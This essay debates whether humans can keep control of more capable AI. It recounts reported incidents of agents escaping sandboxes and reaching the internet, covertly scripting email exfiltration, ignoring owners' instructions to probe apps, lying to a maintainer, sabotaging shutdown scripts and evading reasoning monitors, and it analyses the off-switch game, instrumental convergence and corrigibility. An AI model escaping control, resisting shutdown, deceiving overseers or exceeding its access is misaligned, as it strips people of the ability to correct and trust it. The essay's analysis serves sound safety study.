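During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

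Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

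On 17 October an OpenAI research model in a training run was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. When the record of its work grew long, the agent replaced it with a summary, as agents routinely do. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) reports that the summary was accurate, but that the agent then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. OpenAI's new automatic monitoring found the scripts, which never ran, and no harm followed. The company suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, but it isn't sure.

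Agents already on sale have ignored their owners too. The security company NewCore found that two agents made by Musk's company xAI tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. One owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that none of the attempts reached any employee data.

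### Bad engineering or a warning?

LeCun blames the people in charge. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable", that he had "zero concerns" about them, and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

There is good evidence that July's attack was preventable. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but they weren't running on this test. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a new test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. Both results come from OpenAI, which has an interest in them and knew by then what to look for. A 100-fold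 drop would still leave seven of the 700 attackers. But the agents recruited one another, so a much smaller group might never have started.

LeCun's other claim, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", holds for some incidents. It fits Opus 4.7 and an experiment in October, in which the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to find the answers to maths problems that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. The agents ended up probing the real website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the problem set, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The claim doesn't fit the agent with the fitness document, because nobody had asked for anything to do with email. Nor does it fit the agents in July, which OpenAI had asked to break into the software it gave them, not into another company.

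Hinton sees the same incidents as early signs of a trend. He told CNN that he thinks AI systems will show "more and more ability to escape control" as they get smarter. He doesn't believe people will be able to contain such systems by outthinking them. He also pointed out that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once, but added that nobody really knows what AI will be like in ten years.

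Christiano went further, speaking in Toronto in November 2026. Field reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risks within six to twelve months. His example came from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on a public site for programmers. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, the agent lied about what it had done and invented a second user to vouch for it. Its behaviour fits Christiano's view that training rewards high scores more than honest work. But deceiving one volunteer is far short of a takeover, and the example gives little support for his time frame.

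The two readings lead to different predictions about the next generation of models. If LeCun is right, incidents per agent should fall as companies seal their test environments and leave their monitors on, even though the models become more capable. If Hinton and Christiano are right, each repair should last only until a more capable model gets past it, and models should get better at hiding what they do. Amodei made the most specific forecast in September 2026, when he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's could be capable of taking over the entire internet, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports.

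Some of the facts fit both readings. September's escape depended on a configuration error, which LeCun would expect, but it happened after OpenAI had made security a priority, which Hinton would expect. OpenAI had also tested the environment that failed in July, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about.

Incident counts don't establish how well developers control their systems either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. California is suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 such incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But if companies are running more agents and looking harder for incidents, the totals could rise even while each agent becomes safer. People also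 blame AI for things it didn't do. In November the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence had caused a series of outages. Investigators and the companies traced them to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is a better comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on his blog, thezvi. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they also see the model's actions.

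These are one company's tests of one new model, but they favour Hinton's reading and weaken the best evidence for LeCun's. OpenAI's case that it could have prevented July's attack rests largely on monitors that read what agents write as they reason. A monitor that could have caught those agents may miss GPT-6.2 Astra doing the same thing.

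## Does a less intelligent party lose control to a more intelligent one?

Hinton doubts that people could outthink a smarter system. This is one form of the gap argument, which people have made about machines since the first computers, mostly by using animals as examples.

### From Turing to Hinton

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives people power over other species, so if they build systems more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than they are. In a radio talk, also in 1951, Turing considered switching the machines off at strategic moments, but thought that people would feel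 humbled even if this worked. He compared the danger to that of being overtaken by pigs or rats, which he said worries nobody because they have lived beside us for so long without getting much cleverer.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, thought the outcome depended on the machines' aims. Good (1959) predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that machines would design better machines in an "explosion", which could end in utopia or in human extermination. He wrote that it was important to give them the aim of serving people. Good (1966) called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But a machine that honestly tells people how to control it is already under a good deal of control, so the proviso assumes much of what people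 would need to achieve. Gizmodo noted that writers who quote the sentence often leave the proviso out. Good had opened the 1966 paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine soon, but in 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

The animal comparison became central with *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that our own fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he wrote that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow".

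Hinton told a New Yorker writer in 2015 that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". Hendrycks (2023) later took up this line in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hinton allowed one exception, a baby and its mother, and in 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that this was the only example he could find. According to ABC Color, he explained in Tenerife that a baby's cry can determine what its mother does because instinct pushes her to respond.

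### When should we expect the abler party to win?

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into steps, found four speakers making the gap argument. The argument is that AI surpasses people, that a far more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and that people therefore cannot control it. These steps leave out what the AI wants. A grandmaster could exploit every weakness in a child's chess but might choose to teach her instead. Twelve speakers in the same study made an argument that includes a conflict of aims.

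In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) was more careful and set out three conditions for a control problem: the AI and its maker have different interests, the AI is more powerful, and it wants more than the combined resources of its maker and everyone no more powerful than its maker (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2020, *On Controllability of AI*). An AI that wants less might leave its maker alone. Gans added that an AI would face the same problem if it built a more powerful AI, and so might decide not to. That could slow Good's intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't help people who had already lost control to the first AI.

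Gans's conditions treat power as given, whereas the gap argument has to get from intelligence to power. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. A more intelligent party should have that kind of power over a less intelligent one if:

1. Their aims conflict.
2. The abler party has channels through which it can act, such as hands, weapons, money or people who will do as it asks.
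3. It is better at the skills that decide the conflict, by enough to outweigh the other side's advantages in resources, time and position.

The third condition concerns particular skills because one mind can be better than another at some skills and worse at others. Russell points out in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this does nothing to protect them.

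Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that nobody can fully control a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. The conditional version of the argument does not include a claim about every possible mind.

### Gorillas, mice and rats

Gorillas meet all three conditions. People want the forests where gorillas live, for timber and farmland. They have chainsaws and guns, and they can plan years ahead. Few of the people who clear a forest wish gorillas harm.

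Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the danger from AI seriously but calls the comparison between species "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. This is because chimpanzees have little reason to fight mice and no means of reaching most of them. Carlsmith also notes that a single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

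Even with all their tools, people do not control every less intelligent animal. Rats thrive in London, although Londoners have tried to get rid of them for centuries. On the island of South Georgia, conservationists dropped some 300 tonnes of poisoned bait from helicopters and declared the island free of rats in 2018. Nobody will do that to London, because Londoners don't want to live in a city covered in poison. London's rats would lose that protection if someone invented a cheap poison that harmed only rats.

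Carlsmith's most important doubt is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can steer much of the process that produces an AI. He adds that whether they can steer it well enough is a separate question. The evidence from other species is also weaker than it looks. Many species have lost out to humans, but humans are the only species that has ever beaten all the others in this way, so these cases are closer to one observation than to thousands.

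### Babies, cats and a fungus

A baby can get its mother out of bed at night by crying, but it cannot choose her job or stop her from having it vaccinated. The baby can influence a few of her actions because she wants it to live. That desire evolved because mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants.

The instinct also has limits. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy described how mothers who lacked food or help abandoned newborns in many societies, including European cities whose foundling homes took in thousands of babies a year. Their mothers left them even though they cried as loudly as other babies. Hinton's example therefore shows that a helpless party can do well when the abler party cares about it, but not that the helpless party can make the abler one care.

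House cats use the same instinct. In a study published in 2009, Karen McComb and colleagues at the University of Sussex recorded the purrs of ten cats, both when the cats were begging for food and when they were not. They played the purrs at equal volume to 50 people, who judged the begging purrs more urgent and less pleasant. Even people who had never owned a cat heard a difference. The begging purrs contained a cry-like component at around 380 hertz, far above the low rumble of an ordinary purr and within the usual range of a human baby's cry, about 300 to 600 hertz. When the researchers removed only this component, listeners found the purrs less urgent.

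The study measured how urgent a purr sounded and did not test whether owners then fed the cat sooner, though that seems plausible. The cat does not need to understand its owner for this to work. It only has to learn that one kind of purr brings breakfast. The owner still controls almost everything else in the cat's life, including whether it goes outdoors, has kittens or stays in the house at all.

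Parasites have no intelligence, but they get more from their hosts. When the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects a carpenter ant in a Thai forest, the ant leaves its nest, climbs to a leaf about 25 centimetres above the ground, bites into a vein and dies there. The fungus then grows out of the ant's head and releases spores. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that breeds in cats, can make infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats.

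These are exceptions to Hinton's rule, but natural selection produced them. Over a very long time, strains of fungus that happened to drive ants to a good height left more offspring. The fungus has direct chemical access to the ant's body, and the ant doesn't understand what is happening. Developers have direct access to a language model's weights, which is more than any employer has to an employee's brain. But they don't have millions of years to find out by chance which changes work, and the model may be able to work out what they are doing.

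### Employers, politicians and experts

People hire experts because the experts know more than they do. Economists call the employer the principal and the expert the agent, and they have studied for decades how the agent can serve his own interests at the principal's expense.

Suppose an estate agent keeps 1.5% of the price of a house. If waiting another week would bring an offer $10,000 higher, the seller would gain most of the $10,000 and the agent only $150, so the agent may well advise the seller to take today's offer. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared nearly 100,000 house sales around Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes. Those homes stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer and sold for about 3.7% more than similar homes that agents sold for clients. The clients kept legal control of the sale but still lost several thousand dollars each, usually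 without noticing.

Barings, a British bank more than 200 years old, lost much more. Its trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, also ran the office that recorded his trades, so he could hide his losses in a secret account. His managers in London didn't understand how he made his apparent profits, but they kept sending him money. By February 1995 he had lost £827 million and the bank had failed. Singapore sent him to prison, but only after the bank had failed. Leeson was not obviously more intelligent than his managers, but he escaped their control because he knew about the losses and they didn't.

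Control in these cases comes from ownership and law. An employer can dismiss an expert without understanding the expert's work, and a court will uphold the dismissal. Most experts also care about their reputation and would rather do the job well.

Elected politicians manage specialists in much the same way. The sociologist Max Weber wrote a century ago that a minister facing trained officials is like an amateur facing an expert. Yet in April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had openly challenged his policy in the Korean War and knew far more about war than Truman did. The constitution gave Truman the authority, but the dismissal worked because the other officers obeyed him and another general, Matthew Ridgway, was able to take over. Politicians also depend on outsiders to tell them when an agency misbehaves, which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins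 and Thomas Schwartz compared in 1984 to relying on fire alarms instead of police patrols. This works as long as somebody outside the agency can recognise the misbehaviour.

### How much is a knight worth?

Chess shows how far resources can make up for a lack of skill. The players' aims conflict completely, and no human can match the best programs in an even game. One of these programs, Leela, therefore also plays handicap games, starting without one or more of its pieces.

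In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played 31 slow games against Leela, which started each one without a rook. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the handicap program on his home computers, uses such results to estimate the rating at which a human would break even.

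The standard rating formula turns these estimates into expected scores. If a player has rating $H$ and the break-even rating is $B$, the player should score about

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(B-H)/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Take a master rated 2400, and assume that Leela with all its pieces would have a rating of 3500 on the human scale:

| Pieces Leela gives up | Break-even rating | Master's expected score |
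|---|---|---|
| None | 3500 (assumed) | 0.2% |
| One knight | about 2600 | 24% |
| One rook | about 2400 | 50% |
| Two knights | about 2000 | 91% |

Without a handicap, the master scores about one point in 560 games. With an extra knight he scores nearly one point in four games, and with two he is the clear favourite. These figures are rough because few people have played slow handicap games and the formula was meant for games without a handicap. But they show that a modest advantage in resources can offset an enormous difference in skill.

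The same advantage helps much less when the human has to hurry. With a few minutes per game, Leela without a rook scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight. Other top-50 players had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 such games (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura also lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook and drew a match of very fast games with an extra queen (all three of his results are in Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

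In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 fast games when it gave up its queen for a knight. Only Jeffery Xiong did, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

Leela overcomes these handicaps by exploiting human weakness. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in handicap games, keeping the position tense matters more than finding the best move, and that the program may even sacrifice more pawns to do so. In Jerusalem it complicated the game until its opponent overlooked something. Nobody beat it there with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost despite an accuracy of 90% or more.

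In a conflict with an AI, people would start with a far bigger advantage than an extra queen in chess. They own the power stations, the data centres and the banks, and they have armies. LeCun could fairly say that this makes human defeat look remote. However, a chess player wouldn't give an extra rook to a program because it had been helpful, and companies give agents access to email, money and computer networks for that reason. Agents can also act in seconds on matters that take people hours to check. Unlike a chess player, who can see every move, people may not see everything an agent does.

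### Do the most intelligent people rule?

LeCun thinks it is a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. He wrote in a post on X that the smartest people do not rule the rest, and that the staff of politicians and business leaders are often smarter than their bosses. He also argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution in social species with hierarchies, not from intelligence. Chimpanzees and wolves have this wish, while orangutans, which are clever but solitary, do not.

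He is right about who rules. Renée Adams and colleagues looked up the test scores of Swedish chief executives in military conscription records covering about 1.3 million men. The typical head of a large company had scored higher than about 83% of the men. So intelligence helps, but roughly one man in six scored higher still, and hardly any of them run a large company.

A boss can control a more intelligent employee, but this tells us little about very large gaps in intelligence. Both people can read a contract, tell a lie and hire a lawyer, and money, charm or having arrived first easily outweighs a small lead in intelligence. No such advantage has let gorillas make up for the much larger gap between them and humans.

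LeCun's point about dominance covers only one source of conflict. A farmer who clears a gorilla's forest does so to grow maize, not to dominate gorillas. An AI with no ambition could similarly come into conflict with people, for instance if being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task.

### Technology and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that people owe their power more to technology and knowledge than to individual intelligence. Modern humans are biologically much like their ancestors of many thousands of years ago, yet they can change the planet's climate. On this view, people should worry about how much power they give to AI systems, which they can limit without outthinking the systems.

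Intelligence alone does not give control, as smallpox shows. The virus has no intelligence, yet for thousands of years it killed people who were about as intelligent as we are. It stopped spreading in 1977 because people by then had vaccines, freezers, record-keeping and the World Health Organization.

But not every mind can use technology and institutions. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua did better than Donald on many early tests, but she never learned to speak, and she could not learn most of what a child can learn in a human household. Language models have already learned a great deal from human writing, and they can write programs and run a company's accounts. Carlsmith similarly argues that artificial agents could form groups and use technology, as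 the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Institutions also tend to work among near equals. A law restrains a clever fraudster because police officers, accountants and judges can understand what he did, and because together they are stronger than he is. Truman could replace MacArthur because he had Ridgway to take over. When the gap is very large, institutions protect the weaker party only if the stronger one chooses to maintain them. Many countries have laws about how much space a chicken must have, but people wrote and enforce those laws, and they can repeal them if eggs get expensive. Hinton made much the same point in Tenerife, saying that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and so do not consider them worthy of rights.

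Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people will have other AI systems to help them control an AI. A bank could use one model to check another's trades, as it now uses auditors to check its traders. This would greatly narrow the intelligence gap, as long as the checking models are honest and do not collude with the model they check.

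## Can a more intelligent system be built to accept human control?

A bank that uses one model to check another still has to get the checking model to do what the bank wants. That would be much easier if neither model had any reason to resist. LeCun thinks machines will have a reason to resist only if somebody gives them one.

### Would a machine resist the off switch?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those with one. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

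The argument assumes that a machine can get a wish to survive only from evolution or from its designers. Language models might also get one from the human writing they learn from, since most people want to stay alive. A machine may also have a reason to avoid shutdown without wishing to survive.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained that reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. If it plans how to win as many games as possible, it can work out that it will win none after somebody unplugs it. Bostrom argued more generally in 2012 that staying in operation, keeping its present goals and gaining resources help a system achieve almost any final goal, so very different systems should end up pursuing all three. Researchers call these instrumental goals. Bostrom agrees with LeCun and Zador that intelligence does not determine a system's final goals,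 but he doesn't find this reassuring, because almost any final goal leads to the same instrumental ones.

This argument, too, assumes that the machine plans ahead, takes into account that people can switch it off, and has a way to prevent this that would set back its objective less than shutdown would. It also assumes that nothing else in the objective outweighs the benefit of preventing shutdown.

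Russell put the argument to LeCun in a public online exchange in 2019, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the chance of shutdown is 5%, the expected reward is 0.95 if the robot leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button.

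LeCun replied that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave out safeguard terms. Russell's conclusion holds for the problem as he set it, but LeCun is right that a small change to the objective reverses the result. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.05 for pressing the button is enough. That penalty would not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door, however. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write each one into the objective.

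LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, which helps with short tasks. Bostrom had considered a similar idea in *Superintelligence*, with a machine that has to make exactly a million paper clips. The machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has some reason to stay on and count again.

LeCun's most practical suggestion was to let people add new terms to the objective when problems appear. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Facebook could change that objective because its software didn't plan ahead to keep it. A machine that plans ahead has a reason to prevent such a change, since pursuing a different goal would make it less likely to achieve its present one.

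On his website, TurnTrout, the AI researcher Alex Turner complains that nobody in the exchange debated the right question, which is how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy or that training produces it. Suppose, for example, that a machine can end up in one of four states: switched off, or one of three others that it can reach only by staying on. If each state is equally likely to be the best one for its goal, staying on will be the best strategy in three cases out of four. With 99 other states, it will be the best strategy in 99 cases out of 100. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general theorem in 2021. But developers don't choose goals at random and training doesn't produce perfect planners, so the theorem gives no probability for real systems.

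Experiments with language models support both sides. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a script would shut down their computer if they went on to the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs when it was instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told models clearly that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared in their tests. So an ordinary task can lead a model to resist shutdown, as Omohundro predicted, but a clear instruction can prevent this, as LeCun would expect.

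### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun doesn't want to depend on such instructions. He proposed a different kind of system in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) and later named it objective-driven AI. He presented it at MIT in the lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023) and again at Harvard the next year.

His MIT slides describe language models as uncontrollable. If each token has a probability $e$ of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of $n$ tokens is acceptable with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 tokens, this probability is 37%. But the formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake, and current models often correct their mistakes.

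An objective-driven system would plan each action in six steps:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, $s_0$.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, $a_0$ to $a_{T-1}$.
3. The world model predicts the state that follows each action.
4. A cost module scores these predictions. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs, which the designers fix in advance, penalise dangerous states anywhere along the way.
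5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total cost, repeating the previous three steps until it stops finding improvements.
6. The system carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

In the version that LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, showed at Harvard, the total cost of a plan is

$$F = C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} G_k(s_t)$$

where $C_{\text{task}}$ is the task cost and each $G_k$ is one guardrail cost. Engineers have long planned in this way to control machines, but classical methods don't learn the world model and the costs from data.

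Suppose a kitchen robot has to fetch a cup. It gives each plan a cost equal to the time in seconds plus 1,000 times the predicted probability of hitting somebody. The direct route takes 10 seconds with a 2% chance of a collision, so its cost is 10 + 20 = 30. A detour takes 18 seconds with no chance of a collision, so its cost is 18. The robot takes the detour, although nobody trained it to avoid that particular collision. This is an advantage over a language model, which has no separate guardrail that its developers can read and that applies to every plan.

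### What can go wrong with a fixed guardrail?

Now suppose the robot's world model has learned from homes without babies, and it predicts a 0.1% chance of hitting a crawling baby when the real chance is 2%. The robot calculates the cost of the direct route as only 10 + 1 = 11, so it takes that route. The guardrail is as the designers wrote it, but the prediction is wrong. LeCun's MIT slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. A cautious robot could plan for the worst case instead of the average, but it could only consider cases that its world model includes.

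The cost functions can be wrong as well. LeCun's examples of guardrails include not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. A robot can measure the distance between its arm and a person, but no sensor measures whether a plan will deceive somebody. Designers would have to train a network to recognise deception, and freezing the network afterwards would preserve its mistakes.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined this difficulty in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun had suggested that the fixed costs could make a system find human joy and praise rewarding. Byrnes imagined a network trained to predict how people label videos for joy, praise and pain. A system that strapped people to beds and gave them heroin might score very well with this network, provided they kept thanking it. Byrnes thinks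 the design could lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody first works out which costs to write.

Searching through plans makes such mistakes worse. If many plans are equally good, and their estimated costs have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best out of ten will look about 1.5 better than it is, and the one that looks best out of a million will look about 4.9 better. A more capable planner considers more plans, so the same cost function becomes less reliable as the planner improves.

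Three further features of the design weaken the guardrails. A module called the configurator sets how much each fixed cost counts, so a low weight could switch a guardrail off without altering it. The system can also turn a practised plan into a quick reaction that runs without using the world model or the costs. Finally, LeCun is right that designers can leave out a survival instinct, but some of his proposed fixed costs come close to one because they give the system a stake in its own survival. His paper mentions pain, hunger and low energy reserves, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* includes damage to the agent.

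LeCun also has to decide who may change a guardrail. In his 2022 paper, he says that neither learning nor outsiders should be able to change the fixed costs, so that behaviour doesn't drift. In the 2019 exchange, he expected machines to be easier to control than humans because people could modify their objectives directly. A bad guardrail can't be corrected if nobody can modify it, but if people can, a system that plans to minimise its present costs may have a reason to stop them.

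### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton told a conference in August 2025 that people should not try to dominate AI, and that companies should instead give it "maternal instincts" so that it treats humans as its babies, as Fortune (2025) reported. In Tenerife in October 2026, he said we should think of these systems as our mothers, not as "our ridiculous assistants".

Hinton also considered what would happen if a superintelligence could rewrite its own code. A mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton wants developers to design AI in the same way, ABC Color reported. This uses Bostrom's point about keeping one's goals to people's advantage, since a machine that cares about people has a reason to go on caring. Unfortunately, the same reasoning applies to a machine that cares about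 something slightly different.

LeCun partly agreed with Hinton. According to The Decoder, he called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own and named subservience to humans and empathy as two of the guardrails he would build in. But mothers are not subservient to their babies, and the two guardrails can conflict. If a drunk man asks his AI assistant to order another bottle of whisky, subservience would lead it to order the bottle, but empathy may lead it to refuse. For people to stay in charge, LeCun needs subservience to outweigh empathy.

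Some people object to Hinton's aim itself. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, said at the same 2025 conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Another objection is that babies grow up and make their own decisions, whereas people would presumably remain the babies of a superintelligence forever.

Nobody knows how to build a maternal instinct into an AI. Developers can reward a model for responses that people find caring, but this may teach it to flatter them, as GPT-4o did partly because it was trained on users' approval. A mother also favours her own child over other people's, so developers would have to get the AI to care about everybody, including people who never use it.

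### The off-switch game

Russell has proposed a machine that doesn't know exactly what people want and treats their decisions as evidence of what they want. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

In the game, a machine has a plan and can carry it out, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow the plan or switch the machine off. The machine wants whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether the plan is good. Say the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth

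$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person judges perfectly, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. The machine prefers to wait because the off switch protects something that it cares about.

Real people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad, she allows a good plan with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

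$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.2 \times (-20) \times e = 8 - 12e$$

This is more than 4 only when $e$ is below one third. Above that, the machine expects to do better by ignoring her.

The limit also depends on how confident the machine is. With the same gain and loss, it changes as follows:

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting alone | Machine defers if the overseer's error rate is below |
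|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

An overseer here is a person or weaker system that judges the work of a more capable system. As a machine becomes more capable, it will usually become more confident in its plans, and its overseer will find them harder to judge. If the machine is 99% confident in a plan, an overseer who is wrong one time in twenty has already lost her influence over it, even though that error rate would be excellent in most jobs.

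If the machine's confidence is justified, people lose nothing on average when it ignores the off switch, because its judgment is better than theirs. But a machine can be 99% sure of what people want and still be wrong. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that such a machine may ignore the switch when its designers have made an error in its beliefs or in what it values, which is when people most need the switch to work.

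In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber, Scott Emmons, Russell and others studied a version of the game in which the machine and the person each see things the other doesn't. Even when the person reasons perfectly, the machine sometimes does best by avoiding the off switch, because the person would be deciding without facts that the machine has.

### Machines that accept correction

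In the off-switch game, the machine's obedience depends on its opinion of its overseer. Many researchers would prefer a machine that accepts correction even when it thinks the overseer is wrong. Nate Soares and three colleagues named this property in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible machine lets people shut it down or change it, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, keeps its safety mechanisms working, and passes these traits on to any system it builds.

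Soares and colleagues examined a machine that pursues its normal goal until somebody presses a shutdown button, and then pursues the goal of shutting down. If it expects 10 points from normal work and 0 from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from reaching the button. If shutting down earns 20, it has a reason to get them to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Designers can remove both incentives by making shutting down worth exactly 10, but then the machine also has no reason to repair the button or to put one into any new machine it builds. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

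The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more precise in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to get the shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more weight an agent gives to the distant future, the more it will sacrifice.

Thornley proposes dropping one of the conditions, completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or values them exactly equally, in which case any small improvement to one of them settles the choice. People's preferences are sometimes incomplete. A student who can't choose between law and music may still be unable to choose after the lawyer's salary rises by $100 a year. Thornley wants agents that lack a preference in this way between shorter and longer runs, but still prefer better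 results among runs of equal length. Such an agent would do good work while it ran and wouldn't give anything up to run longer. In 2024 he and colleagues trained simple agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, where they collected coins efficiently but chose at random between shorter and longer runs.

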